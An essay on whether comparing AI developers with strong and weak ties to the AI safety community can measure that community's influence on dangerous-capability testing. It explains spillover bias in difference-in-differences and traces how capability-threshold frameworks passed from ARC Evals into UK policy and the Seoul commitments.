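# The missing untreated control group in measuring the AI safety community's influence on industry practice

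## The comparison between developers and what it assumes

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, non-profits, funders and online forums whose members worried before 2023 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It includes members who have since taken jobs in AI companies or governments. Several of the largest AI companies now test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, which is much of what the community had asked for. How much of that testing would exist without the community?

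One way to measure the AI safety community's influence is to compare companies that have close links to it with companies that have few, much as medicine compares treated and untreated patients. The data are mostly public. But the comparison assumes that the community's ideas stayed within the companies it had links to, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

### Tests, frameworks and ties

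A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could carry out catastrophic acts, such as making biological weapons or mounting major cyberattacks, or give serious help to someone who wanted to. The developer typically takes a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and gives it suitable tools and tasks that resemble steps in such an act. It then compares the model's score with that of human experts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, describes many examples. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols and gave the same questions to 12 people with PhDs; an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons, and separately gave the model 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing software vulnerabilities.

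A frontier safety framework, also called a responsible scaling policy or frontier safety policy, is a company's published plan linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The idea came from the AI safety community. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, METR counted twelve company policies. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for new safeguards), and eight stated conditions for halting development. The twelve companies include Amazon, NVIDIA, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which few people would think of as close to the AI safety community.

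Testing is a fair outcome to measure, because much of the community set out to bring it about. *Have We Already Lost*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan, as its author understood it in 2024, to steer talented people into testing. The tests would help build political will, and they were necessary for voluntary promises of the form "if the model can do this, we will do that". One commenter objected that this was the plan of one cluster of people, not of the field as a whole. Some in the community also disapprove of the result, though whether testing does any good is a separate question from who caused it. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, calls testing by outside organisations the community's flagship project and argues that it has helped the AI companies more than the public.

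A strongly tied developer is an AI company with many direct links to the community through founders, staff, funding or evaluation contracts. The three strongly tied developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic is the clearest case. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* notes Anthropic's many ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that overlaps heavily with the safety community. The ControlAI adviser's essay, which argues that the testing organisations lack independence, points out that OpenAI received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded one of them, Apollo Research, and that the chief executive of another, METR, had earlier worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind.

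Weakly tied developers have few such links. The main developers in this group are Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. This sorting involves some judgement. xAI is hard to classify because its founder, Elon Musk, personally supported a California AI safety bill while the company said little about policy. "Weakly tied" also describes only a company's direct links, so it leaves open how much of the community's influence reached the company by other routes.

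### The natural-experiment argument

In a natural experiment, circumstances have sorted cases into groups much as a lottery would. There is a reasonable argument for treating AI developers this way. All nine companies build general-purpose language models with broadly similar methods, compete for many of the same engineers and customers, and have commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. Their links to the community depend heavily on who founded them and who funded them early on. For Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, those facts predate the first safety framework, so they did not result from the companies' decisions to test.

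If the weakly tied developers test as much as the tied ones, the cause must be something they share, such as fear of lawsuits, demand for reliable products, or the alarm any engineer would feel at a model that can write working cyberattacks. On this reading, the community made little difference. If the weakly tied developers test much less, the shared pressures were evidently not enough to produce testing, and since the ties are the most visible difference between the companies, the community made a large difference. Another merit of the argument is that the result could count against either side. A sceptic who thinks any competent company would have built these tests anyway should expect little or no gap.

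There is a large gap. The table gives the index's grades for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Ties | Grade, summer 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Published framework, 2026 | Biological and chemical tests reported, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
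| Anthropic | Strong | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Strong | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Strong | C- | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Weak | D | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Weak | F | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Weak | F | F | No | No details |
| DeepSeek | Weak | F | F | No | No |
| Alibaba | Weak | Not graded | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Weak | Not graded | F | No | No |

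On the American grade scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3 points and an F is worth 0, the three strongly tied developers averaged 2.3 in 2026 and the six weakly tied ones averaged about 0.3, a difference of two letter grades. Taken as it stands, the argument implies that the community mattered a great deal.

The same table gives a different impression when the two editions are compared. The tied developers rose by 0.3 points on average, and the four weakly tied developers that appear in both editions rose by 0.25. Letter grades are coarse and one year is a short time, so these figures are weak evidence. But the gap between the groups barely changed, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the community had no influence that year. The two weakly tied developers that improved, Meta and xAI, are also the two with published frameworks.

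The measure has problems too. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute is also a non-profit devoted to large-scale risks from technology, so it grades companies partly on the community's own idea of good practice. And the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *Model Evals for Dangerous Capabilities*, a community member's summary of good testing practice, says that one good test is worth more than many bad ones, but adds that its author had not worked out which tests were good.

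Better measurement could fix some of this, but not the argument's underlying assumption about what we can learn from the weakly tied developers.

### Control groups and the no-interference assumption

Saying that the community caused a company to test means comparing what the company does with what it would have done otherwise. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Anthropic has one potential outcome with its ties to the community and another without them, and nobody will ever observe the second. Every causal question about a single case has this problem. For example, nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug.

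Researchers usually estimate what would have happened to the treated cases without the treatment by using the average outcome of a control group that did not receive it. This works only if the control cases resemble the treated ones in the other respects that matter. The control cases must also be free of any effects that spread from the cases that received the treatment.

This no-leakage condition is called the non-interference assumption, which holds that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. It is the main part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide for people who run field experiments, notes that most analyses of experiments make the non-interference assumption, often implicitly. SUTVA also requires the treatment to be the same for every unit that receives it. That is doubtful here, since a founder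 who fears catastrophe and a contract with an outside tester are different kinds of tie.

EGAP uses vaccination to illustrate how non-interference can fail. Researchers randomly choose some of 50 villages for a vaccination programme. But people from nearby villages mix, so an untreated village close to a treated one has fewer sick visitors. In an invented example, 30 in every 100 people would fall ill if there were no programme anywhere. With the programme, 5 in 100 fall ill in the vaccinated villages and 12 in 100 in the unvaccinated villages next door. A researcher comparing the two groups would credit the programme with preventing 7 cases per 100 people, when it prevented 25 per 100 in the vaccinated villages and 18 per 100 in the villages next door. If the programme had eliminated the disease from the whole district, neither group would have any cases, and the comparison would show no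 effect.

Choosing the villages at random does not prevent this. The untreated villages are similar to the treated ones, but they cannot show how many people would have fallen ill in a district with no vaccine.

### What happens when the ideas travel

EGAP's guide separates four conditions: treated or untreated, each with or without spillovers from other units. The natural-experiment argument needs developers that are untreated and free of spillovers, which the guide calls pure control. If the community's ideas reached Meta or Mistral indirectly, those companies are untreated with spillovers, and both halves of the argument fail.

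The finding that weakly tied developers test as much as tied ones cannot show whether the community failed completely or succeeded completely. The two groups would test equally if the community had no influence, but also if it had persuaded the whole industry, just as a very successful vaccine leaves no difference between villages.

A large gap is somewhat more informative, but it shows only how much further the tied developers went than companies that the community may also have influenced. Meta, for example, tested a version of its model Muse Spark that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. It concluded that the unprotected model met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released Muse Spark with safeguards that it judged sufficient to bring the risk down. These steps closely resemble those in the tied developers' reports. The comparison treats Meta's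 D+ for this work as the untreated level, so subtracting it from a C+ leaves out any part of Meta's practice that began with the community.

The error could also run in the opposite direction. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. If that is partly a reaction against the safety community, Mistral might have tested more had that community not existed, and the gap would then overstate the community's effect. EGAP warns that the direction of such errors is generally very hard to guess.

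The comparison is less clear when ideas spread only in part, as they can. Anthropic uses CyberGym, a set of vulnerability tasks, to assess cyber risk. Z.ai's technical report for its GLM-5 model also includes CyberGym, but presents the model's score of 43.2% as a measure of ability, with no link to risk. Whether a benchmark on its own counts as dangerous-capability testing depends on whether one cares about the measurement or about what the company does with it.

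The suspected routes are international summits, government safety institutes, laws, an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, and large business customers. There is some reason to take them seriously. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on how to compare companies' frameworks, says that all the frontier companies have adopted the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which call for such frameworks, and that law in the European Union and California increasingly requires them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*, also found a few jurisdictions turning voluntary practices into legal requirements. This doesn't prove that the community was behind the summits and laws, but it does mean that a company with no safety-minded founder and no contract with METR can still face a demand for tests that METR would recognise.

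The comparison therefore needs a world that nobody has seen. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a piece of speculative fiction from the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines one in which language models arrive later, inside cloud companies, as dull business infrastructure. Nobody budgets for safeguards, and firms respond to each mishap by adding another monitoring dashboard. The story says explicitly that it is not evidence, but one detail is useful: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist in it. Removing the community might remove the tied developers altogether, and might change how soon anyone built a model worth testing. Mistral's behaviour in 2026 is a poor guide to a world that different.

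The comparison has two problems besides contamination. People who already feared catastrophe chose to found and join the tied companies, and they might have tested their models even without the community. Weakly tied developers may also have less to test for. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, and the community's own summary of good practice allows lighter testing for models that are still well short of dangerous. Assigning ties by lottery among equally capable developers would remove both problems, but contamination would remain. The companies without ties would still attend the same summits and answer to the same laws, so their testing would not show what they would have done if the community had never existed.

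## How spillovers bias the comparison

Comparing grades in a single year attributes every difference between the groups to the community. Researchers who cannot assign a treatment at random often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group over the same period. This removes the effect of differences between the groups that stay constant, such as the size of their legal departments. Between the two editions of the *AI Safety Index*, grades rose by 0.3 points for the strongly tied developers and 0.25 for the weakly tied ones, a difference of 0.05 grade points.

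The method needs parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Economists have argued at length about parallel trends but paid much less attention to non-interference, which the method also needs. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) lists several influential recent papers on the method that never mention non-interference. Even if parallel trends holds, so that Anthropic and Mistral would have improved at the same pace without the community, spillovers can make the estimate badly wrong.

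### Four effects of a tie

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, studies policies that apply inside a boundary but affect people outside it. In this framework, a unit's outcome, Y(D, h), depends on whether the unit itself receives the treatment (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and on its exposure, h, which measures how strongly the treatment of other units reaches it. Y(0, 0) is the outcome if no unit receives the treatment.

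For AI developers, D is 1 for a company with strong ties to the community, and h is the influence that reaches the company by any route other than its own ties. This definition of h is slightly broader than Butts's, which counts only exposure from other treated units, but the algebra is the same. The broader definition also includes influence that the community could have on Mistral through a government that no tied company had lobbied.

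Once exposure matters, "the effect of ties" could mean several things.

| Effect | Comparison | Meaning for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | What its own ties would do if no influence arrived from elsewhere |
| Spillover effect | Y(D, h) − Y(D, 0) | What influence from elsewhere does, with its own ties held fixed |
| Total effect | Y(1, h) − Y(0, 0) | What its ties and the influence from elsewhere do together |
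| Switching effect | Y(1, h) − Y(0, h) | What its own ties add, given the influence that arrives anyway |

Butts illustrates the difference with a town that builds a library. The library does more for the town if no neighbouring town already has one, so the switching effect depends on exposure. Similarly, a safety-minded founder probably makes less difference to a company that the law already requires to test its models.

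The right effect to estimate depends on the question. A funder deciding whether to help one more safety researcher join a company should care about the switching effect. Someone who wants to know what the community has changed needs the total effect on the tied developers and the spillover on everyone else. Averaging these over all developers gives the industry-wide effect. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, call this the population average policy effect and consider it arguably the most relevant for policy.

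### What difference-in-differences measures

We can derive the bias by breaking each group's change into its components. One component is the untreated trend, the change that would have happened without the community. Under the parallel trends assumption, this trend is the same for both groups.

Change in tied developers = untreated trend + direct effect + spillover on tied developers

Change in weakly tied developers = untreated trend + spillover on weakly tied developers

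Subtracting the second line from the first removes the trend:

Difference-in-differences = direct effect + spillover on tied developers − spillover on weakly tied developers

The direct effect and the spillover on tied developers add up to the total effect on tied developers, so the result is shorter than it looks:

Difference-in-differences = total effect on tied developers − spillover on weakly tied developers

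Butts's decomposition shows that the method subtracts the community's effect on the control group from its effect on the treated group. The estimate is therefore too small if the community improved testing in both groups, and too large if it improved testing at tied companies and worsened it elsewhere.

Spillovers among the tied developers do not cause this bias, but they change what the estimate means. If OpenAI tests more because Anthropic does, that increase is part of the total effect. The estimate is then the effect of the whole group having ties, not the effect of giving ties to a single company.

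The estimate still answers a narrower question if the weakly tied developers receive the same spillover that the tied ones would have received without ties. The difference-in-differences then equals the switching effect, which is how much a company's own ties add in an industry that the community has already influenced. This effect is useful to the funder, but it is a poor measure of what the community achieved. Celli and colleagues show that this effect can be estimated even when spillovers reach every unit, as long as the researcher knows each unit's exposure and compares units with equal exposure.

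### Two worlds with identical scores

An invented example shows how much of the community's influence the comparison can miss. Ten developers, four of them strongly tied to the community, are scored on their testing practice before the community has any influence and again some years later. In World A, testing practice would have changed little without the community. Its ideas change the tied companies most, but they also reach the other six through laws and customers. In World B, lawsuits and frightening cyberattacks would have pushed every company towards testing anyway, and the community adds something only at the four tied companies.

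| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated trend | +10 | +35 |
| Direct effect on tied developers | +30 | +20 |
| Spillover on tied developers | +15 | 0 |
| Spillover on weakly tied developers | +25 | 0 |
| Observed change, tied developers | +55 | +55 |
| Observed change, weakly tied developers | +35 | +35 |
| Difference-in-differences | 20 | 20 |
| Total effect on tied developers | 45 | 20 |
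| Industry-wide effect | 33 | 8 |

In World A, the community's effect is 45 on four developers and 25 on the other six, an industry-wide average of 33. In World B, it is 20 on four developers and zero on the other six, an average of 8. The community mattered about four times as much in World A, but a researcher who sees only the scores cannot tell which world it is. Scoring the companies more accurately would not help, because every company has the same score in both worlds.

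To see what would help, consider the average change over all ten developers. Four rose by 55 and six by 35, so the average is 43. Each developer's change is the untreated trend plus whatever the community did to that developer. Averaging over everyone and rearranging gives:

Industry-wide effect = average change − untreated trend

If the trend is 10, the effect is 43 − 10 = 33, and if the trend is 35, the effect is 43 − 35 = 8. The scores supply the 43, but researchers can't recover the trend from the gap between the groups because the subtraction removed it. This is normally an advantage of difference-in-differences, since researchers can estimate an effect without knowing what would have happened anyway. But when the treatment has also changed the control group, they need to know the trend to estimate the effect.

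Published safety frameworks allow a rough version of this calculation with real companies. No company had a framework before September 2023. By 2026, all three strongly tied developers in the *AI Safety Index* had one, as did two of the six weakly tied developers, Meta and xAI, which is a gap of 67 percentage points. If there were no spillovers, the weakly tied group would show the untreated trend. A third of the companies, or three of the nine, would then have published frameworks anyway, and the community would deserve credit for two of the five that exist. If no company would have published one without the community, which is at least arguable because METR introduced the idea, the community would deserve credit for all five, but the gap would still be 67 points.

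### When the ideas reach everyone

The problem gets worse as the community gets more successful, because the estimate, which is the gap between the two groups, shrinks as the true industry-wide effect grows. If the total effect on the tied developers stays at 45 points, as in World A, and none of it reaches the other six, the gap is 45 and the industry-wide effect is 18. With a spillover of 25, the gap falls to 20 and the industry-wide effect rises to 33. If the weakly tied developers catch up completely, all ten companies improve by 55 points, the gap is zero, and the industry-wide effect reaches its highest value, 45.

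A gap of zero, as in the vaccine example, can result from complete success or complete failure. Mealli and Viviens add that it can also result from a treatment that harmed both groups equally. Any other gap is just as ambiguous, since infinitely many pairs of effects have the same difference.

Further assumptions would narrow this down. If we assume that the community did not reduce testing at weakly tied companies on average, the gap is a lower bound on the total effect for tied ones. In the example, the effect is then at least 20 points for the tied developers and at least 8 for the industry. Mealli and Viviens also consider a weaker assumption, that the treatment affects the treated group at least as much as the control group, whatever the direction. Their example is a new mine whose polluted air reaches distant residents but harms those next door more. Under that assumption, a positive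 gap implies a positive effect on the treated group. That effect must be at least half the gap, or 10 points in the example, because the control group cannot have lost more than the treated group gained. Both assumptions seem plausible for AI developers, but either could fail, because influence can also push companies the other way.

### Spillovers that reduce testing

The community might make some companies test less, and a backlash like the one that may have affected Mistral is only one possible cause. A small developer might leave biology testing to Anthropic and OpenAI because they already publish what models can do in that field. Or the companies tied to the community might hire most of the people who know how to write such tests. These are guesses about motives and would be hard to confirm, but each effect would lower the control group's scores and so widen the gap between it and the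 tied companies.

*A Simple Approach to Staggered Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Fiorini, Lee and Pfeifer, 2024) calls a spillover diffusion when it has the same sign as the direct effect and displacement when it has the opposite sign. Its example of diffusion is a water treatment plant that also cleans the water of villages downstream. Its example of displacement comes from a study of car thefts after some states began fitting certain models with tracking devices. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without the devices. A simple comparison of the two groups of states would include that increase in the devices' estimated benefit.

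A well-known study of the minimum wage may have the same problem. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and found that average employment rose by 0.59 full-time-equivalent workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in eastern Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger concluded from the difference-in-differences of 2.75 that the higher wage had increased employment, but most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. Mealli and Viviens suggest that some Pennsylvanians may have crossed the border for better pay, in which case the policy itself caused part of the fall. They point out that the wage rise could have reduced employment in both states, with the larger loss in Pennsylvania.

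A similar reversal is possible in the AI example. In World C, the untreated trend is +45, the community adds 10 points at each tied developer, and a backlash lowers each of the others by 10. Tied developers again rise by 55 and the others by 35, so the gap is still 20. But the industry's average rise is 43, so the industry-wide effect is 43 − 45 = −2, which means the industry would have tested slightly more if the community had never existed.

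World C may be unlikely, but it shows that a large gap is compatible with an industry-wide effect below zero, and that the lower bound of 8 holds only if the average spillover is not negative. Spillovers bias the gap only if their average is not zero. If the community's influence raised testing at Meta and lowered it at Mistral by the same amount, with no effect on the rest, the gap would correctly estimate the total effect on tied developers. There is no reason to expect the spillovers to cancel in this way. Fiorini and colleagues note that displacement can also grow over time, because more treated units push their effects onto fewer untreated ones.

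### Using distant controls

The usual fix is to use control units that the treatment did not reach. Researchers drop the untreated units close to a treated one, or estimate a separate effect for them, and use only the distant ones to measure the trend. Butts shows that this recovers the total effect under two main conditions. Spillovers must fall to zero beyond some distance, with some units lying beyond it, and those distant units must share the trend that the treated units would have followed without treatment. Researchers need to know how far spillovers can reach, but not how they travel.

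Butts applies the method to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal programme that from 1934 built dams and supplied cheap electricity. The standard estimate is that the programme raised manufacturing employment in its counties by 5.6% per decade from 1940 to 2000. Allowing for spillovers up to 200 miles away cuts this to 3.5%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Surrounding counties appear to have lost manufacturing jobs because of the programme, so including them in the comparison group made it look more effective than it was. Spillovers biased the estimate for farm employment towards zero, because nearby counties lost farm workers too. The standard estimate is a fall of 5.1% per decade, and the corrected one is a fall of 7.4%.

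Clarke (2017), in *Estimating Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers*, tests the method on American bans on texting while driving and finds effects up to 30 kilometres outside the states that passed them. Clarke argues that the same technique can measure distance by the number of steps between two members of a network, or even by ideology. For two AI developers, one might count shared investors, staff who have moved between the companies, or the governments they both answer to.

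Distant units, however, are fewer, which makes the estimate less precise, and they tend to differ in other ways. Two studies of tax incentives for poor neighbourhoods illustrate the choice between nearby and distant comparison groups. According to Butts, Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013) compared neighbourhoods in federal Empowerment Zones, where businesses received tax breaks, with neighbourhoods that had applied for the programme and lost, which were typically far away. The study found large reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko (2010) used land within 1,000 feet of a zone as the comparison and found almost no effect. Butts attributes the difference to benefits that spilled across the boundary, so that the nearby comparison subtracted them from the estimate.

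The explanation is reasonable, but the two studies are less comparable than Butts makes them sound. Neumark and Kolko (2010), in *Do enterprise zones create jobs?*, studied California's state zones rather than the federal ones, and measured employment rather than poverty. They also placed more trust in another control group, areas that joined the same zones later, and still concluded that the zones did not create jobs. The difference in results may therefore come from the programmes themselves, although this doesn't rule out spillovers, because the areas that joined later may have been close enough to benefit early. Rejected applicants are also an imperfect control group. Neumark and Kolko report that Hanson (2009) found a positive effect on employment when comparing federal zones with rejected applicants. The effect was no longer statistically significant once Hanson used the political influence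 of each area's member of Congress to correct for how the government had chosen the winners.

A researcher comparing AI developers faces the same trade-off. Meta competes with the tied companies for engineers and customers, which makes its trend a good guide to theirs but also exposes it to their influence. A more isolated company, perhaps one that sells mainly in China, might be free of that influence but have customers and regulators so different that its trend is a poor guide to Anthropic's.

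If every major developer signs the same commitments at a worldwide summit, as at Seoul in 2024, all of them become exposed at once. Exposure then doesn't fall to zero at any distance, and dropping the closest companies leaves others that made the same promise. Butts notes that the local condition can fail in the same way when a shock spreads through a whole economy, as when New York's economy affects San Francisco. EGAP adds that a 75-kilometre buffer between villages does not help if the influence travels by radio, telephone or internet, as most ideas about AI do.

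A company that signed a commitment at Seoul but did nothing differently as a result would still show the untreated trend and could serve as a control. To identify such a company, however, a researcher would have to know what it would have done without the summit. Similarly, Celli and colleagues prove that even if some units are unaffected, comparisons between units generally cannot recover the effects when the researcher does not know which units those are. If spillovers reach every company, a researcher can still estimate the industry-wide effect by forecasting the untreated trend from earlier data, provided that the trend was stable enough to forecast.

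### Ties that began at different times

The example of ten developers assumes that every tie began at the same moment, but real ties began at different times. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and other companies have hired from the community since. Economists call this staggered adoption, and they often use units that have not yet received the treatment as controls for those that have. With spillovers, a company that is about to form ties may be a poor control because it may already be among the most exposed to the community's influence.

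Staggered adoption also makes the bias harder to predict. The standard regression estimate is a weighted average of many comparisons between pairs of groups, and some of the weights can be negative. Butts points out that the direction of the spillovers then no longer determines the direction of the bias. Even if every spillover on AI developers were positive, the estimate could be too high or too low.

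Fiorini and colleagues can recover the direct effect, but only under two strong assumptions. Some units must never receive the treatment or any spillover, and treated units must be unaffected by spillovers from one another. A village with its own water plant may well meet the second condition, since what happens upstream no longer affects it. That condition is much less plausible for AI companies, which can read each other's frameworks and copy each other's tests.

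Spillovers can also distort the baseline. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) shows that earlier adopters may change a late adopter before it adopts. Suppose spillovers had raised a developer's score by 15 points by 2024, and the developer formed ties in 2025. A comparison that starts in 2024 would include those 15 points in the baseline and so omit them from the estimate of the total effect. Tagawa's remedy is to measure every unit from a date before any unit had adopted the treatment or been affected by it.

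Tagawa also requires the researcher to specify which alternative world the estimate refers to, such as one in which a single group of adopters never adopts and everything else stays the same, or one in which nobody ever adopts. These are very different for AI. If Anthropic had no ties to the community but everyone else kept theirs, the summits and laws might well have gone ahead and still influenced Anthropic. That influence would disappear only in a world without the community.

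Nobody has a map of the distances between AI developers, and these methods can disagree even when distances are measured in miles. Tagawa and Butts, for example, both reanalysed the American programme that opened community health centres in poor areas. Butts found that the centres' effects stayed within the county. Tagawa used counties more than 75 miles from any centre as controls, and found that centres elsewhere also reduced deaths in counties that had their own.

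The *AI Safety Index* grades come too late for Tagawa's remedy. The earlier grades date from summer 2025, almost two years after the first company framework and a year after the Seoul commitments. They already reflect anything the community had changed by then at either group of companies, so the difference of 0.05 can capture at most one further year of influence.

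## How safety-community ideas reached governments

The effects of a law or summit agreement are spillovers if governments adopted it because of the AI safety community, and part of the untreated trend if they would have adopted it anyway. So it helps to know how much governments took from the community before asking how companies responded to governments.

Evidence of influence is good when an official names the source of an idea or a document lists its drafters. It is weaker when someone in the community merely published an idea before a government adopted it, since both may have drawn on the same source. A seat on an advisory board is weaker evidence still, because governments can ignore their advisers.

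### Capability thresholds, from ARC Evals to Seoul

METR developed the idea of capability thresholds that trigger safeguards when it was still ARC Evals, part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who had earlier led a research team at OpenAI, co-founded ARC. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, dates the first version of the idea to early 2023. METR explained it publicly on 26 September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

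When Anthropic announced its policy that same month, it recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired it. Anthropic could have claimed the credit itself, so its statement is stronger evidence than an organisation's account of its own originality. The broader idea of testing for dangerous capabilities came from more people. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) had already argued in May, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, that developers must be able to identify such capabilities. They included staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, academics at Oxford and Cambridge, and Christiano.

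Two governments were in contact with ARC before the public explanation appeared. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the British government, named ARC Evals as a partner in its first progress report. About a week later, the California state senator Scott Wiener announced a bill that would have required AI companies to "practice responsible scaling". ARC Evals' post links to Wiener's announcement and to a speech on the subject by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. ARC Evals revised the post a month later, so the link does not prove that Donelan spoke before the post first appeared. But the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* confirms that she asked companies in September to publish their safety policies.

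The companies did so on 27 October, a few days before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. On the same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices for companies to consider, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Six of the nine matched voluntary commitments that leading companies had made in July, but responsible capability scaling was not one of them. It therefore seems to have entered official policy between July and October, while ARC Evals and Anthropic were promoting it.

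Donelan then put the idea on the summit's agenda. In her opening speech, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she invited developers to discuss "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling". She later told Parliament that she had been advocating it and often compared it to a smoke alarm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). That week, Stilgoe objected in *Figuring on Biggering* that the proposals could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of risk.

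On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments that companies had made for the Seoul summit. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which readers can use to compare the wording.

| | ARC Evals, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
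| What triggers action | Dangerous capabilities that current protections cannot handle | "Risk thresholds", linked to dangerous capabilities | "Thresholds at which severe risks", unless mitigated, become intolerable |
| What the company plans in advance | Which protections each capability requires | Specific mitigations at each threshold | How it will choose mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds |
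| When it stops | It pauses capability improvements until protections are good enough | It prepares to pause if the agreed mitigations are missing | It does not develop or deploy the model if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds |
| Who checks | Outsiders can verify and criticise | Governments receive details, and outsiders verify | Governments help to set thresholds where appropriate, and companies report publicly |

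All three texts share a structure of threshold, safeguard and stopping rule, but the vocabulary changes. ARC Evals' thresholds concern what a model can do, while the later texts set thresholds for risk, which also depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work. The Seoul text still allows companies to define their thresholds by capabilities.

Some of the additions came from elsewhere. The UK paper suggests that a company might accept a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar phrase in British safety regulation. The Seoul text gives home governments a role and refers to international agreements, which suggests that officials had their own concerns. It also leaves out an exception that ARC Evals had proposed. That exception would sometimes have let a developer continue if competitors' models posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted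 other ways of preventing them, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

People close to the process describe the connection in similar terms. Painter calls the Seoul commitments "a very similar set of ideas". In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write that the commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both sources have a stake in the subject. Painter's organisation, METR, advises companies on these frameworks, and the three historians wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that had advised the British government. But the dates and wording support their accounts.

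There is strong evidence that the threshold idea came from the safety community, but only indirect evidence that community members wrote the government versions. The Seoul text names no drafters, and AGORA classifies it as a private-sector proposal even though two governments announced it. National leaders at Seoul agreed to a separate text, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

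### Staff and advisers in the UK

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. He had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. When he arrived, the department had one researcher working on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited people with experience at three safety-community organisations (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI), as well as people from DeepMind and Microsoft. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who worked on AI alignment, helped plan the taskforce's research.

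GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* comes closest to evidence of help with wording. GovAI says it wrote several memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the technology department. GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which also supported OpenAI. The UK paper on company practices acknowledges collaboration with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, but does not identify who contributed which parts. GovAI may have helped write the section on thresholds, but its report does not establish that.

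Some people who had proposed rules for frontier AI later took official jobs. Jade Leung co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose other contributors included GovAI researchers. It argued that industry self-regulation was a useful first step but that governments would need to set and enforce standards. Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023, the month the thresholds paper came out. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which later appointed her chief technology officer. It is reasonable to guess that she influenced the government's version of the proposal, but this is not documented.

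The institute also recruited from outside the safety community. Its early 2024 progress report announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead research on the effects of AI on society. The taskforce's first partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new ways for the public to govern technology.

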